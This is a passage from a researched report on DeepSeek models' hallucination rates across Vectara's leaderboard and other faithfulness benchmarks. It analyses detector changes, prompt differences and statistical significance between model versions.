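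However, this is only one model, and two of its three parents already had hallucination rates of about 8%. If TNG took few of the relevant tensors from R1, the merged model would have inherited little of R1's tendency to hallucinate. The merge therefore does not show which part of R1 causes that tendency.

Testing the first Chimera would be more informative because its merge method is known and simple. A hallucination rate near R1's 14.3% would suggest that the rate depends mainly on the routed experts, while one near V3-0324's 8.0% would suggest that it depends mainly on the parts TNG did not take from R1, such as the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. TNG's model card doesn't include a Vectara rate for that model. Testing merges with different values of λ would also show whether the rate changes gradually or jumps, as the tendency to write a chain of thought does.

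### V3.1: one set of weights, two modes

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. Its earlier chat and reasoning models had separate weights, but V3.1 is a single model that can either reason first or answer directly. The mode depends on the chat template, the fixed text that software places around a user's request. According to DeepSeek's model card, the template for thinking mode ends with a marker that opens a chain of thought, so the model starts reasoning, while the template for non-thinking mode ends with a marker that closes a chain of thought, so the model answers directly. In DeepSeek's online service, "deepseek-reasoner" now selected thinking mode and "deepseek-chat" selected non-thinking mode.

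V3.1's base model also differs from the one that V3 and R1 share. DeepSeek made it by pre-training the older base on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly to improve its handling of long texts. This added about 6% to the original 14.8 trillion. A difference in hallucination rate between V3.1 and the older models could therefore come from pre-training as well as post-training.

#### DeepSeek made no hallucination claim for V3.1

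DeepSeek had announced a 45% to 50% reduction in hallucinations for R1-0528, but it published no comparable figure with V3.1. The release note (DeepSeek, 2025) promoted the model's two modes, faster reasoning than R1-0528, and better use of tools. The model card makes similar claims and adds benchmark results. Neither mentions hallucination, and The Decoder's *Deepseek’s first hybrid model V3.1 surpasses its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* reports no claim about it.

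In September, DeepSeek replaced V3.1 with an update called V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek wrote that the update mixed Chinese and English less often, removed some stray characters and worked better as a programming and search agent. It described the output as more stable but did not claim fewer hallucinations.

The Chinese blog post *DeepSeek V3.1 深度技术解读* ("In-depth technical analysis of DeepSeek V3.1") lists a lower hallucination rate among V3.1's new features and attributes it to better alignment techniques. It gives no figure and cites no DeepSeek source for this. The post also appeared before the model card and gives the context window as 1 million tokens, when DeepSeek's figure is 128,000, so it is not good evidence that DeepSeek made the claim.

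On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, V3.1 in thinking mode answered 93.4% correctly, compared with 92.3% for R1-0528, according to the model card. Both models could search the web. Without search, R1-0528 had scored 27.8%, so nearly all of the improvement on that score came from being able to look up the answers.

#### V3.1's score on Vectara's test

Vectara lists V3.1 with a hallucination rate of 5.5%, an answer rate of 98.7% and an average summary length of 78.0 words. V3.1 therefore failed to summarize about 13 of 1,000 documents, whereas DeepSeek's earlier models summarized them all. These failures do not affect its hallucination rate, which covers only documents that every model summarized.

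The table compares V3.1 with the earlier models. The standard errors use the formula for independent rates with 831 articles.

| Earlier model | Its rate | V3.1's relative difference | Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% | 62% lower | −8.8 | 1.4 | −11.6 to −6.0 |
| V3-0324 | 8.0% | 31% lower | −2.5 | 1.2 | −4.9 to −0.1 |
| R1-0528 | 7.7% | 29% lower | −2.2 | 1.2 | −4.6 to 0.2 |
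| V3 | 3.9% | 41% higher | +1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 3.6 |

V3.1 clearly improves on R1, and its improvement on V3-0324 is just large enough to be statistically significant. The interval for its 29% reduction from R1-0528 includes zero. As with R1T2 Chimera's advantage, that reduction may also reflect shorter summaries, since V3.1's are little more than half as long as R1-0528's. Per 1,000 words, V3.1 makes an estimated 0.73 additions, slightly more than R1-0528.

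V3.1's rate is higher than V3's, but by this calculation the difference could also be due to chance. A paired comparison might give a different answer. The rates correspond to 46 flagged summaries for V3.1 and 32 for V3. In a paired comparison, the difference would be statistically significant if at least 14 articles had flagged summaries from both models. The published rates do not show how many did.

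#### The mode that Vectara tested

Vectara's page describes how the company accessed DeepSeek's V2.5, V3, V3-0324 and R1, but not V3.1, so it is unclear from the page whether V3.1 wrote the summaries in thinking mode.

The leaderboard name "DeepSeek-V3.1" isn't enough to determine whether Vectara ran the model in thinking or non-thinking mode, because Vectara didn't label modes consistently. It listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, adding "Think" to the name when extended reasoning was on, and it turned thinking off for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have no label. But it turned thinking on for IBM's Granite 3.2 models, which have no label either. Summary length doesn't help, because V3-0324, which doesn't use a chain of thought, and R1, which does, both averaged between 77 and 79 words.

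The meaning of the 5.5% depends on which mode was tested. In non-thinking mode, V3.1 replaced V3-0324, so the result would show that DeepSeek had reversed much of that model's decline in faithfulness, but not how often V3.1 hallucinates when it reasons first. In thinking mode, V3.1 replaced R1-0528, so the result would mean that a DeepSeek reasoning model had come within sampling error of V3.

Testing V3.1 in both modes would have been more useful than testing it in only one, because the two modes use the same weights, whereas R1 and V3 differ in post-training. If V3.1 had hallucinated much more when thinking, the chain of thought would have been responsible, at least for this model. Similar rates would have suggested that reasoning before the answer makes little difference when the training is the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate in both modes, but that result may not apply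 to DeepSeek's models because a different company trained it.

### V3.2-Exp and the change of detector

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp at the end of September 2025 to test a way of reducing computation. A model's attention mechanism normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. V3.2-Exp uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of them. DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp on V3.1-Terminus and aligned the two models' training settings so that any difference in performance would reflect the new mechanism.

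DeepSeek reported nearly equal benchmark results for the two models. For example, V3.2-Exp scored 79.9 on GPQA and V3.1-Terminus scored 80.7. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The company did not claim that V3.2-Exp hallucinated less, and there is no obvious reason why sparse attention would reduce hallucination, especially on Vectara's mostly short documents.

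V3.2-Exp has a hallucination rate of 4.6% in the archived leaderboard of 16 October 2025, the last for the original test set. This is 0.9 percentage points lower than V3.1's rate and 0.7 points higher than V3's. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors of about 1 point.

There is also some doubt about which detector produced the 4.6%. The archive is labeled HHEM-2.3, but Vectara named HHEM-2.1 as its detector in April 2025, and the page with the V3.1 result still lists that version. The page may be out of date on this point. Its date line reads 12 August, nine days before eWeek's *DeepSeek V3.1 Launches With Faster Reasoning, Outperforms Popular R1 in Benchmarks* (2025) reported the launch, so Vectara updated the table without updating all of the text around it. HHEM-2.1 probably scored V3.1, but either version could have scored V3.2-Exp.

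Hallucination rates measured with HHEM-2.1 and HHEM-2.3 are not directly comparable. If HHEM-2.3 catches more hallucinations, V3.2-Exp may have improved on V3.1 by more than the published rates suggest. If HHEM-2.3 mainly wrongly flags fewer summaries, the improvement may be smaller, or there may be none.

With that reservation, the results for all the DeepSeek models on the original test set are:

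| Model | Release | Hallucination rate | Approximate 95% range | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5 | September 2024 | 2.4% | 1.3% to 3.5% | HHEM-2.1 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.9% | 2.6% to 5.2% | HHEM-2.1 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 14.3% | 11.9% to 16.7% | HHEM-2.1 |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | 8.0% | 6.1% to 9.9% | HHEM-2.1 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 7.7% | 5.9% to 9.5% | HHEM-2.1 |
| R1T2 Chimera (TNG) | July 2025 | 5.5% | 3.9% to 7.1% | HHEM-2.1 |
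| V3.1 | August 2025 | 5.5% | 3.9% to 7.1% | HHEM-2.1 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 4.6% | 3.1% to 6.1% | HHEM-2.1 or 2.3 |

After R1, DeepSeek's hallucination rates fell with each release, though most of the individual drops are too small to distinguish from chance. V2.5, the oldest model, still has the lowest rate. V3.1's rate is 3.1 percentage points higher, a difference of more than three standard errors, so the later improvements had not returned DeepSeek to its rate on this test before V3 and R1.

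## What other judges and other tests found in 2025

Vectara's rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 come from one test set and one detector. Other groups tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 with different judges, tasks and languages. R1 also did worse than V3 at summarizing conversations and had a lower faithfulness score in a Chinese-language test. But DeepSeek's reasoning models matched or beat its chat models at answering questions about a supplied document.

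### FaithJudge, a judge with annotated examples

HHEM often disagrees with human annotators, so Tamber and colleagues, several of whom were Vectara employees, developed another judge, FaithJudge. It relies on the human annotations in FaithBench, which covers 75 articles from Vectara's original test set. Ten models, none of them DeepSeek's, summarized each article. Of the 750 summaries, the annotators labeled 396 unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 faithful. The share of unwanted hallucinations is high partly because FaithBench's creators chose articles on which detectors disagreed.

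To judge a new summary, FaithJudge gives a language model the article and other models' summaries of it, along with the annotators' labels, the passages they marked and short explanations. If annotators had marked "cannabis" in one summary of the Ashbourne passage, for example, the judge would see their note before assessing another summary with the same word. Tamber and colleagues tested this on each FaithBench summary in turn, showing the judge only the other nine. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%:

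| Judge | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summaries | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| o3-mini-high with the FACTS prompt | 68.8% |
| o3-mini-high with the FaithJudge prompt | 84.0% |

The last two rows use the same OpenAI model, so the 15-point gain comes from the new prompt and its annotated examples. The method's main drawback is that people must first annotate several summaries of every article in the test.

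FaithJudge can be strict about small changes. In an example on Tamber and colleagues' conference poster, an article about an explosion at a Chinese factory calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic". xAI's Grok 3 left out "reportedly" in its summary, and FaithJudge rejected the summary for that and two similar changes.

However, FaithJudge often misses benign additions. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) but only 34 of the 84 benign cases (40%). It also wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful summaries (13%). Vectara's annotators classed most of R1's hallucinations as benign, so FaithJudge would probably find a smaller gap between R1 and V3 than HHEM did.

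Tamber and colleagues also ranked FaithBench's ten models by how many hallucinated summaries each had written. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotators, and Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would differ on about 22, so the leaderboard's order was only a little better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors FaithJudge because it judged the same articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard used a much larger set.

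Even when the judge is given annotated examples, hallucination rates depend heavily on which language model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini-high. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 (6%) as hallucinated, o3-mini-high itself flagged 64 (13%), and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The ranking of models varied less, and all three judges found the most hallucinations in Llama 4 Maverick's responses.

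### R1-0528 on the FaithJudge leaderboard

By July 2025, Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) had ranked 46 models with o3-mini-high as the judge. R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated reasoning model, was fourth, behind three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. It was the only DeepSeek model on the list, so the ranking cannot show whether the gap between R1 and V3 remains under a different judge. R1-0528 does compare much better with other companies' models under FaithJudge than under HHEM.

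The benchmark adds articles, questions and business data from RAGTruth to 72 of the FaithBench articles. The table gives the number of hallucinated responses for three models:

| Task | R1-0528 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench articles (72) | 15 | 29 | 14 |
| Summaries of RAGTruth articles (150) | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Answers to questions about passages (139) | 6 | 7 | 4 |
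| Descriptions of businesses from data (150) | 17 | 30 | 7 |
| Overall rate | 9.8% | 15.9% | 6.3% |

On Vectara's original leaderboard, GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of summaries and R1-0528 in 7.7%. FaithJudge reverses their order. On the 222 summaries alone, it flagged 12% of R1-0528's and 20% of GPT-4o's, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. The two leaderboards may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large reversal.

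Part of the explanation may be that FaithJudge passes more benign additions. The prompts may also matter. The original leaderboard asked models to "stick to" the passage, while the FaithJudge benchmark's system prompt explicitly forbids external knowledge and inference, and R1-0528 may have followed the explicit ban more reliably. The benchmark also uses different articles and leaves out RAGTruth articles on which annotators had found no hallucinations by any model, so its rates are not comparable with the 7.7%.

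Other companies' models show no consistent effect of reasoning under FaithJudge. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B hallucinated in 81 of the 222 summaries, and its chat model Qwen2.5-32B in 46. HHEM, a different judge, had also found a large gap between Qwen2.5-32B and an earlier version of QwQ. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall hallucination rate was about 16% both with and without extended reasoning, and Claude Opus 4's was lower with it (14.1%) than without it (19.6%).

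*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's own benchmark, added tests of images, factual recall and web search to the original test of grounding. It reports its main results for proprietary models, so it doesn't help compare R1 and V3, whose weights DeepSeek releases. The available figures for R1 and V3 from the FACTS method are the ones Vectara published in January, in which R1's rates were only slightly higher than V3's.

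### Questions with no answer in the document

Lech Mazur, who publishes benchmarks on GitHub as lechmazur, tested a different kind of faithfulness. Models receive a recent article and a misleading question that the article does not answer. Mazur calls a made-up answer a confabulation. He checked by hand that the articles answered none of the 201 questions. The articles are newer than the models' training data, so the models can't have learned their contents in training.

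A model could avoid confabulation by declining every question, so Mazur also asks 2,612 hard questions that the documents do answer. The non-response rate is the share of these that a model declines. Mazur's overall score is the average of the two rates, and lower is better:

| Model | Confabulation rate | Non-response rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 17.3% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| R1-0528 | 12.9% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
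| V3-0324 | 39.1% | 13.2% | 26.2% |

Mazur added R1 and V3 on 7 February 2025 and noted that R1 did better than V3, which suggested that reasoning helps. The August table lists the March update, V3-0324, but not the original V3. R1's confabulation rate is less than half V3-0324's, a difference of about five standard errors. R1 also declined fewer answerable questions, so greater caution does not explain its low confabulation rate.

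R1-0528 confabulated slightly less than R1, though the difference could be due to chance. It declined twice as many answerable questions, which left it with a worse average. Greater caution may also partly explain why R1-0528 hallucinated less than R1 on Vectara's test, but models have fewer occasions to decline when summarizing.

Mazur kept only questions on which at least one model had confabulated, to limit manual checking, so the confabulation rates are not typical of everyday use.

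#### Mazur's criticism of automatic judging

Mazur also criticized "a popular hallucination leaderboard on GitHub" that uses a model to evaluate summaries. The description fits Vectara's leaderboard. Mazur had found that this method led to "a very high error rate and different rankings" and warned that it could be very misleading, but gave no figures.

FaithBench supports part of this criticism. The open version of HHEM did little better than guessing on whole summaries, and Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 of 45 pairs of models differently from the annotators. However, in Vectara's human check of 50 pairs of summaries, nearly all of HHEM's flags were correct, and its errors were mainly missed hallucinations, especially in V3's summaries. R1 did add unsupported content, but V3's reported rate was too low.

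Mazur's results and Vectara's can both be right, because the tests measure different behavior. If a user asks R1 what value the police put on the plants in the Ashbourne passage, R1 could correctly answer that the passage gives no figure. R1 could still call the plants "cannabis" in a summary, because the word is probably correct and nobody asked whether the passage identifies them. Mazur's test would count the answer in R1's favor, while Vectara's would count the summary as hallucinated.

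The age of the articles also matters. R1 had learned in training that *Weekly Idol* was South Korean, and it could use that fact in a summary. It has much less background knowledge of events after its training. Testing R1 and V3 on summarizing the articles in Mazur's benchmark would show how much of R1's higher rate on Vectara's test depends on familiar subjects.

#### Answerable questions and incorrect passages

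The company kluster.ai ran a larger test of questions about documents, the *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*. Verify, a hallucination detector that kluster.ai sells, judged the answers. The test uses 10,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a short passage, mostly from Wikipedia-style articles. Models may write up to three sentences, must use only information from the passage, and must say so if they do not know the answer.

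In kluster.ai's test, R1-0528 had a hallucination rate of 2.3% and V3-0324 had 4.7%, a difference of about nine standard errors. The same two models had nearly equal rates on Vectara's summaries, at 7.7% and 8.0%. When kluster.ai moved the passage to the system prompt, the rates rose to 3.5% for R1-0528 and 7.7% for V3-0324. They were similar when the passage and the question came in separate messages. R1-0528's rate stayed at about half of V3-0324's in all three layouts.

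*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's chains of thought, compared the original R1 with V3 in a smaller experiment. It gave both models 100 general questions along with passages that were sometimes wrong or irrelevant. A faithful model should follow even a wrong passage, and R1 and V3 each did so for 78% of the questions. When the passage was irrelevant, R1 correctly declined to answer 94% of the time and V3 93%.

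The test had 100 questions, so it could have missed a real difference of several points. But it found no evidence that R1 overrides a supplied text with its own knowledge more often than V3 does. This is compatible with Vectara's test, where R1 mostly added information missing from the passage instead of contradicting it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* includes a chain of thought that suggests how this might happen. R1 identified that the passage did not help with the question, but still answered correctly from memory. If R1 does the same when it summarizes, its additions do not come from a failure to understand the passage. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example from a question-answering task and R1 declined to answer in nearly all such cases.

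### Summaries of conversations

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Not?*, compared R1 with V3 on summaries of conversations in English and Chinese. The researchers, at universities in Macao and Portugal, used four existing datasets with human-written reference summaries. The table gives the models' ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many single words a summary shares with the reference:

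| Conversations | Number | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger chats, English | 819 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| Everyday spoken dialogues, English | 1,500 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Customer service, Chinese | 800 | 51.5 | 54.4 |
| Academic meetings, English | 56 | 19.8 | 21.3 |
| Committee meetings, English | 72 | 24.2 | 27.1 |
| Product meetings, English | 151 | 25.6 | 28.8 |

V3 has the higher score in every row. The meeting scores are for summaries that answer a specific query. Transcripts of the academic and committee meetings average more than 13,000 tokens, so V3's advantage is not limited to short texts like those in Vectara's original test set.

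ROUGE-1 does not measure hallucination, however. A faithful summary scores low if it uses different words from the reference, while a summary that swaps two speakers can score high. BARTScore is more relevant, because one of its variants compares the summary with the conversation itself. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each word of the summary is, given the source:

BARTScore = average of ln(probability of each word, given the source and the preceding words)

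On the messenger chats, R1 had a BARTScore of −2.40 and V3 had −2.03, which correspond to typical word probabilities of 9% and 13%. The gap was larger on the spoken dialogues, where R1 scored −2.40 and V3 scored −1.92. Unsupported details would lower the score, but so would unusual paraphrasing. Jin and colleagues found that R1's summaries of the chats contained slightly more novel wording than V3's, so R1's lower BARTScore is not clear evidence of hallucination.

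The worked examples in some prompts may have put R1 at a disadvantage. DeepSeek had found that such examples consistently make R1 perform worse. Jin and colleagues included 10 for the messenger chats, 20 for the spoken dialogues and 5 for the Chinese conversations, and they chose these numbers by testing GPT-4o. The examples can't explain the whole gap, because the prompts for the meetings contained none and R1 still scored lower.

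These results show that R1's summaries are further from what people write, in two languages and for several kinds of conversation. They are consistent with R1 adding or elaborating more than V3, but they don't measure its hallucination rate.

V3 also did unusually well in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), which tested 17 models. It scored 0.68 on SummaC, an automatic measure of whether a source's sentences support those in its summary. The next-best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.35. The study suggests that DeepSeek optimized V3 to avoid misrepresenting its sources. V3 could also have scored higher because it stayed closer to the original wording, since SummaC can easily match a copied sentence with its source. Either way, comparing R1 with V3 holds R1 to a high standard.

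### The Hong Kong test in Chinese

In September 2025, the University of Hong Kong published a test of 37 Chinese and American models. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, evaluated them in Chinese and gave separate scores for two kinds of hallucination. Factual hallucinations conflict with the real world. Faithful hallucinations, despite the name, are failures to follow the user's instructions or the supplied text. Higher scores are better. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* lists these results for DeepSeek:

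| Model | Factual score | Faithful score | Final score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 | Joint 14th |
| R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 | Joint 20th |

R1 was slightly better on facts and 12 points worse on faithfulness. This resembles Vectara's finding that R1 adds true information it should have left out. But only part of the faithfulness score concerns a supplied text.

The researchers based that score on two types of question that required no outside knowledge. Some tested whether the model followed instructions about content or format, such as writing a short essay that contains the word "trees" exactly three times, or describing the sky without using the word "sky". Others asked the model to extract information, assess a viewpoint or draw an inference using only a given passage. In one example, the passage says that archaeologists have found far fewer gold and silver artifacts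 than classical texts describe, but the finds provide concrete examples of form and decoration. The model has to reject a statement that the finds are more valuable than the written records, because the passage never compares their value.

R1 could have lost its 12 points on either type. A model that miscounts "trees" fails to follow an instruction without adding anything to a source. R1 also scored slightly below V3 in DeepSeek's own results on IF-Eval, which tests instructions of this kind.

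The gap may also be only three questions. All 37 faithful scores are multiples of 4, as they would be on a test of 25 equally weighted questions. On such a test, V3 would have passed 20 questions and R1 17, and the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points, as large as the difference itself.

Other models in the table give the result some support. HKU Business School lists four more models both with and without thinking:

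| Model | Factual score without and with thinking | Faithful score without and with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64, 73 | 96, 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57, 60 | 88, 84 |
| Qwen 3 | 51, 55 | 76, 76 |
| Grok 3 | 36, 29 | 84, 76 |

With thinking, all four models except Grok 3 have a higher factual score, but none has a higher faithful score. HKU Business School concluded that reasoning models are better at avoiding hallucinations than general-purpose ones, but these pairs support that only for factual hallucinations. Each difference is small, and a gap of 4 points could come from a single question.

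The table lists DeepSeek's models only as "DeepSeek-V3" and "DeepSeek-R1", although DeepSeek had updated both by the time of publication. If the researchers used the updated models, the closest comparison would be with V3-0324 and R1-0528, which were level on Vectara's test.

### Overgeneralized science summaries

A summary can also be unfaithful without adding a new fact, for example by making a scientific finding sound broader than the original text does. Peters and Chin-Yee tested for this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the source abstracts or articles.

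Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: unquantified statements about a whole category of people or things, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations for action. According to one abstract, a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients. A reader could easily take this as a general medical conclusion instead of the result of one study.

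In March 2025, the researchers had DeepSeek's chatbot summarize 100 medical abstracts with three different prompts. Of the original abstracts, 20% already contained a broad conclusion, so they subtracted this from the share of summaries that did:

| Prompt | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Increase over the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for a summary | 46% | 26 points |
| Request to work step by step | 68% | 48 points |
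| Request to avoid inaccuracies | 87% | 67 points |

DeepSeek overgeneralized much more when asked to be accurate. The difference between the first and last prompts is nearly seven standard errors. GPT-4o also overgeneralized more when told to avoid inaccuracies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralized less. For DeepSeek at least, a general request for accuracy was no substitute for specific instructions about what a summary may contain.

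Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness may reward confident, broad statements over cautious ones. This is similar to Vectara's overhelping hypothesis for R1, but Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment did not test the cause. They call the model only "DeepSeek" and accessed it through its website, so their results do not distinguish R1 from V3.

Peters and Chin-Yee's standard is also stricter than many readers would apply. It counts changing "was associated with a lower risk" to "is associated with a lower risk" as an overgeneralization, even if the study's evidence justifies the broader claim. They did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so the percentages measure how often DeepSeek broadened a claim, not how often it made a false one.

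### Results by test

The table includes the tests that compared a DeepSeek reasoning model with a DeepSeek chat model. Some tests used the updated versions, so not every row directly compares R1 with V3.

| Test | Result | Position of the reasoning model | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard, HHEM | R1 14.3%, V3 3.9% | Behind | Any content that the source does not support, even if true |
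| Jin and colleagues, dialogue summaries | R1 43.9, V3 47.2 on messenger chats (higher is better) | Behind | No error count; the score falls when the wording differs from a human-written summary |
| HKU Business School, faithful score | R1 68, V3 80 (higher is better) | Behind, possibly by chance | Breaking an instruction, or an answer that the supplied text does not support |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, incorrect passages | R1 78%, V3 78% (higher is better) | Level | Not following the supplied passage |
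| Mazur, confabulation | R1 17.3%, V3-0324 39.1% | Ahead | Answering a question that the document does not answer |
| *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, questions about passages | R1-0528 2.3%, V3-0324 4.7% | Ahead | An answer that contradicts the passage or adds to it |

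## November 2025 to late 2026: a harder test set and the V4 models

In November 2025, Vectara moved its leaderboard to a new set of more than 7,700 longer and harder articles and gave the models a stricter prompt. R1's hallucination rate fell from 14.3% on the original test to 11.3% on the new one, while V3's rose from 3.9% to 6.1%. R1's rate is now about 1.9 times V3's, down from 3.7 times. V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has a rate of 4.2%, the sixth lowest of 111 models.

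### Why Vectara changed the test

By late 2025, many models had such low hallucination rates that their scores on the original test barely differed. Rates of 0.6% and 0.7% on 831 documents correspond to five and six flagged summaries, so one summary could change which model ranked higher. Vectara also wanted longer and more varied texts, closer to the documents companies give language models.

The new test set has 7,731 articles on technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. They range from 50 to about 24,000 words, according to Vectara's GitHub page. Half the documents in the original set had fewer than about 217 words. Vectara classes 3,792 of the new articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity.

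One of Vectara's examples of a simple text is a news article in which a writer describes living with panic attacks. Its example of a complex text, from a processor's technical manual, explains how 16 pins control the device's startup. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which it tries startup methods, pins 5 to 7 are reserved, and pins 8 and 9 select an Ethernet setting. A summary can easily assign a function to the wrong pins. This would misreport information in the source, whereas calling *Weekly Idol* South Korean adds information that the source doesn't contain.

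Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates tended to rise with article length.

Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers cannot train their models on them. As a result, outsiders can no longer judge the summaries again, as they could with the original set.

Vectara also changed how it calculates the rate. It used to count only the articles that every model had summarized, but now it counts all the articles that a given model summarized. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. In an extreme case, a model that would have hallucinated on 10% of the articles could decline half of that 10% and lower its rate to 5.3%, with an answer rate of 95%. Vectara publishes answer rates to make this visible, and it left models with answer rates below 95% out of its chart of the 25 best.

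### A prompt that forbids outside knowledge

The original prompt left unclear whether a model could add a small clarification. The new one rules this out with the words "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." R1 would clearly break this rule by calling the plants in the Ashbourne passage cannabis.

The prompt also requires summaries to keep the tone of the passage, leave out any introduction, and stay within 20% of the original length. The limit matters most for short texts. A summary of a 50-word article may have at most 10 words, which leaves almost no room for background information. By comparison, R1's summaries on the original test averaged 77 words. For a 24,000-word article, the limit is 4,800 words, far more than a concise summary needs.

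Under the new rules, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarize the text if there is too little content. The original prompt did not include this option. When PaLM was given a single sentence about Veeru Devgan, it invented a family history, but under the new rules it could have declined.

These rules affect what the models write but not how Vectara scores it, because HHEM compares the summary with the article and does not use the prompt. A summary that exceeds the length limit still counts as faithful if the article supports everything in it.

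### DeepSeek's rates on the new test

Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026 gives these hallucination rates for DeepSeek's models. The ranges extend two standard errors on either side of each rate, calculated with n = 7,700.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Approximate 95% range | Rate on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 11.3% | 10.6% to 12.0% | 14.3% |
| V4 Pro | 8.6% | 8.0% to 9.2% | Not tested |
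| V3 | 6.1% | 5.6% to 6.6% | 3.9% |
| V3.2-Exp | 5.3% | 4.8% to 5.8% | 4.6% |
| V4.1 Flash | 4.2% | 3.7% to 4.7% | Not tested |

The larger test set makes the rates much more precise. For R1, the calculation is:

standard error = sqrt(0.113 × 0.887 / 7,700) ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points

On the original test, R1's standard error was 1.2 points. V3's is now 0.27 points, so the gap of 5.2 points between the two models has a standard error of 0.45 points if the rates are independent:

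95% interval = 5.2 ± 1.96 × 0.45, or about 4.3 to 6.1 points

Differences too small to interpret on the original test can be meaningful on the new one. V3.2-Exp is 0.8 points below V3, about twice the standard error of that difference. On the original test it was 0.7 points above V3, which could easily have been chance. V4.1 Flash is 1.1 points below V3.2-Exp, more than three standard errors.

#### Which versions Vectara tested

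Vectara's announcement of the new test lists the reasoning model only as "Deepseek-R1", which could mean the original R1 or the May 2025 update, R1-0528. DeepSeek's online service had switched "deepseek-reasoner" to V3.1 in August 2025, so Vectara probably ran the downloadable weights or used another company's service. The name "V3" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the original V3 or V3-0324.

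The versions matter because a mix-up could produce the smaller ratio by itself. The rates on the original test give these ratios:

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Ratio on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | V3 | 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | V3 | 2.0 |
| R1 | V3-0324 | 1.8 |
| R1-0528 | V3-0324 | 1.0 |

The R1 and V3 rows on the new leaderboard more likely describe the models released in January 2025 and December 2024 than later updates, because Vectara listed the updates under their own names on the original leaderboard. If one of the rows did describe an updated model, a ratio of about 1.9 would not be surprising.

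Vectara's announcement also doesn't specify whether it ran V3.2-Exp in thinking or non-thinking mode. The names V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash don't identify a mode either, so those models' hallucination rates cannot show how reasoning before the summary affects DeepSeek's newer models.

### Why R1's rate is now about twice V3's

Random variation in which articles were chosen does not explain the change. The logarithm of the new ratio has a standard error of about 0.055, which gives the ratio a 95% range of 1.7 to 2.1. This does not overlap with the range for the original ratio of 3.7, which is 2.5 to 5.4.

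If Vectara tested the same versions as before, the likely reasons are the articles, the detector and the prompt. All three changed at once.

Harder articles can reduce a ratio by causing additional errors in both models. Suppose that they added c percentage points to each model's rate. To bring the ratio down to 1.85, c would have to satisfy:

(14.3 + c) / (3.9 + c) = 1.85, so c ≈ 8.3

The new rates would then be about 22.6% for R1 and 12.2% for V3. The published rates are half of that, and R1's fell instead of rising, so difficulty alone cannot explain them.

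The longer articles may also have helped R1 because a full article usually includes the context that R1 tended to add when summarizing short excerpts. The same detail in a summary would then no longer be a hallucination.

HHEM-2.3 is a plausible reason for the rise in V3's rate. The older HHEM-2.1 missed many of V3's hallucinations but few of R1's, and correcting for this would have lowered the original ratio of R1's rate to V3's to about two. A detector that catches more of V3's hallucinations would also lower the ratio, by raising V3's rate. It would not lower R1's rate, though, unless it also flagged fewer of the kind of details that R1 adds.

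The new prompt is the most likely explanation for the fall in R1's rate. About 10 percentage points of R1's original 14.3% rate came from benign additions, which the new wording forbids. As a hypothetical illustration, if the ban removed half of these additions and harder articles raised the other 4 points to 6, R1's rate would be about 11%, close to the measured 11.3%. The FaithJudge benchmark gives some support to the idea that the prompt lowered R1's rate, because it also forbids outside knowledge and R1-0528 made fewer errors on it than GPT-4o.

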